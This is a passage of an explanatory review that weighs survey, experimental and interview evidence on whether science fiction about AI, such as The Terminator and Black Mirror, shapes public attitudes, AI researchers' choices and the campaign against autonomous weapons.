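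The famous films are a poor explanation for that change, since *The Terminator* was already 36 years old in 2020. During the same period, millions of people began using AI themselves, and the heads of AI companies started calling for a slowdown. The project's broad definition of AI narratives includes those warnings, so narratives in that sense may well have changed opinion. But executives' warnings about their own products are a very different influence from films about killer robots, and evidence that the warnings changed opinion wouldn't show that the films did.

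Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues found in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that Republicans were slightly more opposed to AI than Democrats in 2020. By September 2026 the order had reversed. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Films probably did not cause that reversal. Political leaders are a likelier cause, especially as President Trump has opposed slowing AI down.

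### Differences between countries

Ipsos's 32-country survey *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Culture might explain the difference, since Japanese stories have friendly robots and Hollywood's have murderous ones.

But countries differ in many other ways. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study in which wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful. People in rich countries may have more to lose from automation, or have seen more of what AI does. Trust in government, recent economic growth and the local meaning of a word like "nervous" could also matter. With only 32 countries, researchers can't separate so many possible causes. Latin America is also a difficult case for the idea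 that stories explain the differences, because its audiences have watched Hollywood films for generations.

Several researchers have tried to show that people who consume more stories about AI hold different views on it from otherwise similar people in the same country who consume fewer. They would need to show this to attribute those views to the stories.

### Do science fiction viewers think differently?

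Such studies usually rely on cultivation theory, which holds that years of repeated exposure to a kind of media, rather than any single programme, draw people's beliefs towards what it portrays. George Gerbner, who developed the theory in the 1970s, was concerned with television as a whole, but later researchers applied it to particular genres. If science fiction mostly shows dangerous machines, the theory predicts that heavy viewers will be more hostile to AI.

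Brewer and colleagues surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and questioned 1,205 of them again about six months later. They asked whether respondents supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it, and combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4. People who watched more science fiction were no more or less supportive in March, and their views did not shift in either direction by the autumn. Following technology news was associated with growing support, with a difference of about a third of a point between the least and most frequent followers.

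They also asked what first came to mind when respondents thought of AI. Science fiction came up in 11% of the answers, far more than in the UK, probably because respondents were asked for associations rather than a definition. Thirty-five people mentioned *The Terminator* or its computer, Skynet. Yet those who named a fictional AI were no more opposed to real AI than other respondents, and heavy viewers were no more likely to describe AI as a danger.

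Science fiction viewing did be linked to support when combined with other habits, but the direction depended on the habit. Among people who regularly followed technology news, estimated support was about 0.6 points higher for keen viewers than for non-viewers. Among keen viewers, it was nearly 0.9 points lower for those who often talked about technology than for those who never did. Brewer and colleagues had predicted the first result, on the theory that positive news makes science fiction's friendly machines more believable. They had made no prediction about the second, and suggested afterwards that menacing stories are better topics of conversation. Together with a third combination, of news and talk, these results explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in attitudes, so they need repeating before anyone relies on them.

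Nader and colleagues asked people where they got their information about AI and whether they found its portrayal in entertainment realistic. Of their 1,222 respondents, only 228 thought AI could take over the world, while 624 thought it could replace human jobs. Those who learned about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think it could take over.

People who found the portrayals realistic were slightly more likely to think an AI takeover possible. By the study's counts, 24% of them thought so, compared with 19% of people who found the portrayals unrealistic. They were also more optimistic about AI and less worried about jobs. The direction of cause is unclear, because someone who already thinks AI could take over has good reason to call *The Terminator* realistic.

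The same researchers describe a story coming up in a real decision. After New York's police acquired robot dogs in 2020, members of the City Council compared them to the killer machines in "Metalhead", an episode of *Black Mirror*. The contract ended in April 2021. This is more concrete than most evidence that stories have consequences, but "Metalhead" may only have given a vivid comparison to people who objected to the robots for other reasons.

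Asking people directly whether fiction influenced them does not solve these problems. Santos, Silva and colleagues (2023) asked this in *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, and 113 of their 121 respondents said fiction had influenced them at least slightly. But the researchers recruited partly through online science fiction forums and their own contacts, and 41 of the respondents had doctorates. More fundamentally, people don't know what they would have believed if they had never seen the films.

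### Why viewers are often more supportive

Researchers have found that people who watch more science fiction tend to be more supportive of therapeutic cloning, gene editing and robotic space probes, although Young and Carpenter found that viewers had more reservations about robots.

Television often makes mind uploading horrifying. In "White Christmas", another episode of *Black Mirror*, a man keeps uploaded minds as imprisoned servants. Even so, frequent viewers of science fiction were more supportive of uploading in a February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults. The gap between the least and most frequent viewers was almost one point on a five-point scale. Frequent viewers were also more supportive of terraforming, which means altering other planets so that people could live on them. People who became absorbed in the stories were also more likely to expect both technologies to be developed.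 The total time people spent watching television and films made no such difference.

One explanation is that even a frightening story makes a technology seem possible and exciting. Fiction would then be influencing viewers, but in the opposite direction from the one feared in the 2018 report. The other explanation is that people who already like technology choose to watch science fiction.

A made-up example shows how prior interest could produce the pattern. Take 100 technology enthusiasts, of whom 80% support AI, and 100 other people, of whom 40% do. Suppose that 70 of the enthusiasts and 20 of the others watch science fiction, and that the films change nobody's mind. Of the 90 viewers, 64 support AI, or 71%. Of the 110 non-viewers, 56 do, or 51%. Viewers are 20 points more supportive because more of them were already enthusiasts.

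The films could even be harming AI's reputation without the survey revealing it. If watching them lowered support by ten points in both groups, 61% of viewers would still support AI, compared with 51% of non-viewers. A positive correlation therefore neither rules out the influence that the 2018 report warned about nor establishes the opposite one.

Researchers try to deal with this by comparing people who are alike in traits such as education, age and politics. Brewer and colleagues also accounted for each person's earlier attitude, which makes theirs the best of these studies. But interest in technology is hard to measure, and it could also explain their result for news, because people who follow technology news presumably already liked technology.

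Their finding of no overall link for science fiction is also less conclusive than it looks. Their survey had one question about the whole genre, so the effects of friendly and murderous machines may have cancelled each other out. Cultivation is also especially hard to detect when almost everyone has had some exposure. An American who never watches science fiction has probably still seen Skynet in jokes, headlines and advertisements. These surveys compare people who have seen many such images with people who have seen somewhat fewer, so a belief that nearly everyone had picked up from films would not show up as a difference between the two groups.

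## Experiments and interviews that test whether fiction changes beliefs

Surveys can't easily separate the effect of films from the interests of the people who choose to watch them. An experiment avoids this problem because the researcher assigns people to watch or not at random. In the earlier example of 100 technology enthusiasts and 100 other people, a coin toss for each person would put roughly half of the enthusiasts and half of the others in the group that sees a film about robots, even if the researcher didn't know who the enthusiasts were. The two groups would then start with about the same support for AI, so if they differed afterwards by more than chance would produce, the film caused the difference.

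### A film about a friendly robot

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues ran an experiment with 56 students and two full-length films. They assigned 29 students to watch *Robot and Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends the robot that looks after him. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine. Only the first film has a robot in it, but both are science fiction films of similar length and popularity, and the students found them equally absorbing.

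Afterwards, the students used five-point scales to rate how clear an idea they had of robots that care for old people, how well such robots fitted their own principles, and how willing they would be to use one. They answered the same questions online about 16 days later.

The robot film gave students a much clearer idea of care robots. They scored a point higher than the control group on clarity, and the gap was still 0.97 points two weeks later. But the film had no detectable overall effect on their willingness to use a robot. The difference was 0.16 points straight after the film, with a margin of error of about half a point, and 0.12 points after two weeks.

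Appel and colleagues nevertheless found that the film had a positive indirect effect on willingness. The film raised clarity by 1.00 point. Each extra point of clarity was associated with 0.38 more points of fit with the student's principles, and each extra point of fit with 0.79 more points of willingness. Multiplying these three numbers gives an indirect effect of 0.30 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.70. After two weeks, the effect was 0.32 points.

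An indirect effect of 0.30 is compatible with an overall effect of 0.16 if the film also put students off in some other way. Appel and colleagues suggest that understanding a technology better may sometimes make people like it less. They also think their sample may have been too small to detect an overall effect.

The indirect effect is weaker evidence than it looks, because random assignment covers only the first link. The other two links are correlations between answers, and a student who already liked robots would probably give high scores on both fit and willingness. One question about fit was whether using care robots was "in line with my principles", which is close to asking whether the student would use one. Even the result for clarity may partly reflect memory of the film, since one question was whether students could name chores that such a robot might do.

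The experiment is therefore good evidence that a film can give people a lasting idea of a technology, but not that it makes them want the technology. It also used a sympathetic robot, so it doesn't show whether frightening films create fear. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a story about dangerous human overreach might have had a more negative effect.

Dystopian fiction can change beliefs in experiments on topics other than AI. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Contrary to conventional wisdom, the stories did not reduce trust in politics. Researchers who test frightening AI films should probably measure more than fear, since the films could change something else.

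### Reminding people of killer robots

Political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter studied a much smaller exposure to fiction through priming, which means bringing an idea to mind before asking a question to see whether people's answers change. They describe the study in Good Authority, a political science publication. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Half were first asked which hit science fiction films and series they had seen, and the rest were asked this afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made people more hostile to them.

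Neither the label nor the film questions had a significant effect on opinion overall. In a post for the blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter reports that 500 people in a YouGov survey answered a question about "autonomous weapons" and another 500 answered the same question about "killer robots". The difference between the two groups' answers was within the margin of error. Most Americans opposed the weapons under either name, and nearly 40% were strongly opposed.

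People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed, especially if they answered the film questions first. Young and Carpenter did not randomly assign how much science fiction people had seen, so the link between viewing and opposition is only a correlation, as in other surveys. They did randomize the order of the questions, however, so being reminded of the films may itself have made keen viewers more opposed.

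Researchers need to replicate that result. The Good Authority article calls the effect among fans strong but gives no figures. Four years earlier, in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014), Carpenter described a national survey with the same design, in which neither watching films nor the prime significantly affected support for the weapons. The effect seems to appear only when researchers single out the keenest viewers, and differences in small subgroups often arise by chance.

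Few respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their opposition to autonomous weapons. Most opponents gave moral reasons, such as the need for human judgement, the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for a machine's mistake, and the danger that a tyrant might use such machines. Giving the weapons a frightening name did not change people's minds, but Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, reported in Duck of Minerva (2016) that support rises when researchers present the weapons as more necessary.

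A prime can't test the effect of decades of exposure, because both halves of the sample had that exposure. The phrase "autonomous weapons" may also remind people of the Terminator without a prime. Young and Carpenter compared people who had just thought about these films with people who had not thought about them for a while. Even if the prime made no difference, the earlier exposure may still have shaped people's beliefs.

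### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The 2018 report warned that dramatic fears would draw debate away from problems such as biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) call this the distraction hypothesis in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They tested it on 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons in three experiments between February and June 2024. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the style would be the same across groups.

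The table gives the effect of reading about existential risk. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
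| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms if they occur | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Ratings of immediate harms mostly stayed about the same or rose slightly. The exception was the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance. A real drop of that size would be a modest distraction effect, but the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Even after reading about extinction, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

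This is the best experimental evidence on any of the 2018 report's predictions, and it counts against the idea that worrying about extinction makes individuals care less about bias or misinformation. But it is easier for a person to worry about both dangers than for a legislature to debate both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

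Experts whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that stories about superintelligence might distract people from pressing issues. The experiments contradict this if the experts meant that individuals would care less about those issues, but did not test whether institutions would spend less time and money on them.

Hoes and Gilardi also used news rather than fiction, and readers take a headline as a claim about the real world. A film might distract people less because they know it is fiction, or more because it lasts two hours and they remember it for years.

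### Sixty students in Budapest

Interviews can reveal the material people use when they think about AI, which rating scales miss. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest. They interviewed half between October 2021 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and half between October 2024 and February 2025. They excluded students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and anyone who worked in IT. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

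The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good long-term future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student expected to happen. Someone who can describe a robot war in detail may not believe one will happen, and researchers can't use most surveys to distinguish what people imagine from what they expect.

Fifty students brought up science fiction without prompting. Most said that it had influenced them, and seven of the eight who denied any influence had also brought it up unprompted. About a third of the students used a title in place of a description. When asked to describe a bad future, one answered "Like the Matrix!" Another said, "I haven't seen *Terminator*, and even I am influenced by it." People apparently pick up these images from jokes and conversation, so surveys that compare viewers with non-viewers may be comparing two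 groups that have both been exposed to them.

The figure of seven out of eight doesn't show that the seven were wrong about themselves, because a person can mention *The Matrix* to illustrate a fear they have for other reasons, or to explain what they don't expect. Hughes and Kitzinger, whom Vicsek and Pinter cite, had found in British focus groups that people used fiction more to illustrate points about new technologies than as a source of facts. Asking people to imagine a very bad future also invites film references more than asking them to describe AI, as the UK survey did, which may be why so few people in that survey mentioned fiction.

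The students found good AI futures much harder to describe in detail than bad ones. They hoped for better healthcare or safer work but said little about what life would be like, and they named only a few films with positive elements, such as *Star Wars* and *Her*. Their most common idea was that machines would do the chores, so the good futures they described were much like the present with better household appliances. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference between good and bad futures the imagination gap, and they attribute it mainly to a shortage of stories about good futures.

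The shortage of stories is a plausible cause, and some students suggested it. One said that bad futures have more potential for drama, which is also the 2018 report's explanation for why writers favour catastrophe. But bad futures may be easier to describe whatever people have watched, because a disaster is a single event, while a good society depends on many things working. Researchers could test this by asking the same questions about a technology that has few famous films, such as new battery chemistry. If the gap is just as wide there, films are probably not the main reason.

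Vicsek and Pinter think the gap matters politically, because people who can't picture a good future can't easily debate or demand one. They recommend backcasting, in which participants agree on a desirable future and then work backwards to find the steps that would lead to it. Unlike a story, the resulting plan doesn't need drama. However, the interviews provide no evidence that people with more detailed hopes take more political action.

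The students were more sceptical of films when they discussed their expectations. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Most believed it exaggerates problems that have some basis in reality. A few reacted against the films' negativity and became more positive about AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect.

Many students thought that very bad futures could happen, but only in 100 or 200 years. Most experts now expect highly capable AI much sooner, although such AI need not lead to disaster. People who place the danger so far away can take a story seriously without feeling that anyone needs to act.

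Students in the second wave relied less on films for their ideas about AI. In the first wave, in 2021 and 2022, many students had used nothing more advanced than Siri, and science fiction was often their main source of ideas about AI's future. They often assumed that AI could not be truly creative, a view that had largely disappeared by the second wave. By 2024 many students had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. But some thought the old stories were more plausible now that a machine could converse fluently.

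The change can't be confidently attributed to ChatGPT, the obvious explanation, because Vicsek and Pinter interviewed different students each time and news coverage of AI also grew between the two waves. The sample is also small and unrepresentative, and it provides little evidence about older people or engineers. Young, educated city dwellers may fear AI less than other people do, and may have grown up with more dystopian films. The findings may carry over to other countries with similar viewing habits, since Hungarian audiences mostly watch Hollywood science fiction and no student named a Hungarian work.

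In both the interviews and the experiments, fiction gave people a clear picture of a technology much more reliably than it changed their attitude to it. Students in the film experiment understood care robots better but did not become measurably keener to use one, and the Budapest students could describe a machine takeover without expecting it.

The two kinds of evidence conflict on whether fiction influences people. Most of the Budapest students said science fiction had affected them, but when Young and Carpenter reminded people of it, they detected an effect only among fans. The students may have been describing the effect of years of exposure, which the experiment could not test, or they may have mistaken familiarity with the films for influence.

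### Researchers and campaigners

Fiction could also have consequences without changing public opinion, by influencing the few people who build or regulate AI. Sarah Dillon, one of the 2018 report's writers, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed 20 AI researchers in the UK for *What AI researchers read*, a pilot study of their leisure reading. They found that literature plays a part in what researchers study, why they chose the career, and how they form a community, explain their work, think about ethics, and picture the societies their work might lead to.

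*Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon, 2022) reports that one researcher chose cognitive robotics largely because of Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Another said that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* had not given the team its research ideas but had made them think about a cooler interface. Many researchers had to deal with *The Terminator* when speaking to the public, if only to explain why their work was nothing like it.

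Dillon thinks stories very rarely inspire an invention directly. Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a letter to a magazine, though he is famous for inventing it in fiction. She thinks stories may matter more through their effect on who goes into AI research. One major British AI centre named two common areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and a researcher there took this as a hint that she ought to read them. A shared canon written mostly by white British and American men may put off people who don't know or like it.

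These interviews are the most direct evidence that fiction affects AI research, but the sample is biased because it includes only people who became AI researchers. Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard could not count the people who loved Asimov and chose other careers. A researcher looking back may also give a favourite book too much credit. The influence the researchers describe is mostly encouragement to work on AI, which is almost the opposite of the false fears in the 2018 report.

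Fiction seems to have been more of an obstacle for campaigners against autonomous weapons. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and observed their events. Carpenter writes in Good Authority that when a network of concerned scientists and philosophers first asked disarmament organisations for help, the organisations refused because they worried that the issue would look like science fiction. The organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots only in 2013, six years after scientists had begun raising the alarm. Critics had accused the campaigners of nearly the opposite, exploiting Hollywood paranoia.

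Campaigners at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in May 2014 argued about the laws of war and human control over targeting, and none mentioned *The Terminator* or *RoboCop* in their speeches. The speakers who brought up science fiction were defending the weapons and wanted to make the campaign look hysterical. Campaigners have a reason to play down their use of scary films, and they did choose a name that would attract journalists. But Carpenter watched the meeting herself, and the organisations' early refusal is hard to explain if they thought a science fiction image would help them.

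The weapons case supports Vicsek and Pinter's suggestion that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because those concerns resemble film plots. Their interviews offered little direct evidence for this, but in the weapons case the resemblance apparently delayed a campaign by several years. The 2018 report warned that fiction would make people take imaginary dangers too seriously. Fiction can also make people embarrassed to raise real dangers.

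In Carpenter's survey, the label "killer robots" made almost no difference to support for a ban, which suggests that both sides misjudged the public. Critics had thought the words would frighten people, and the organisations had feared ridicule. The survey did not cover the diplomats and military lawyers whom the campaign most needed to persuade, and they may have reacted differently.
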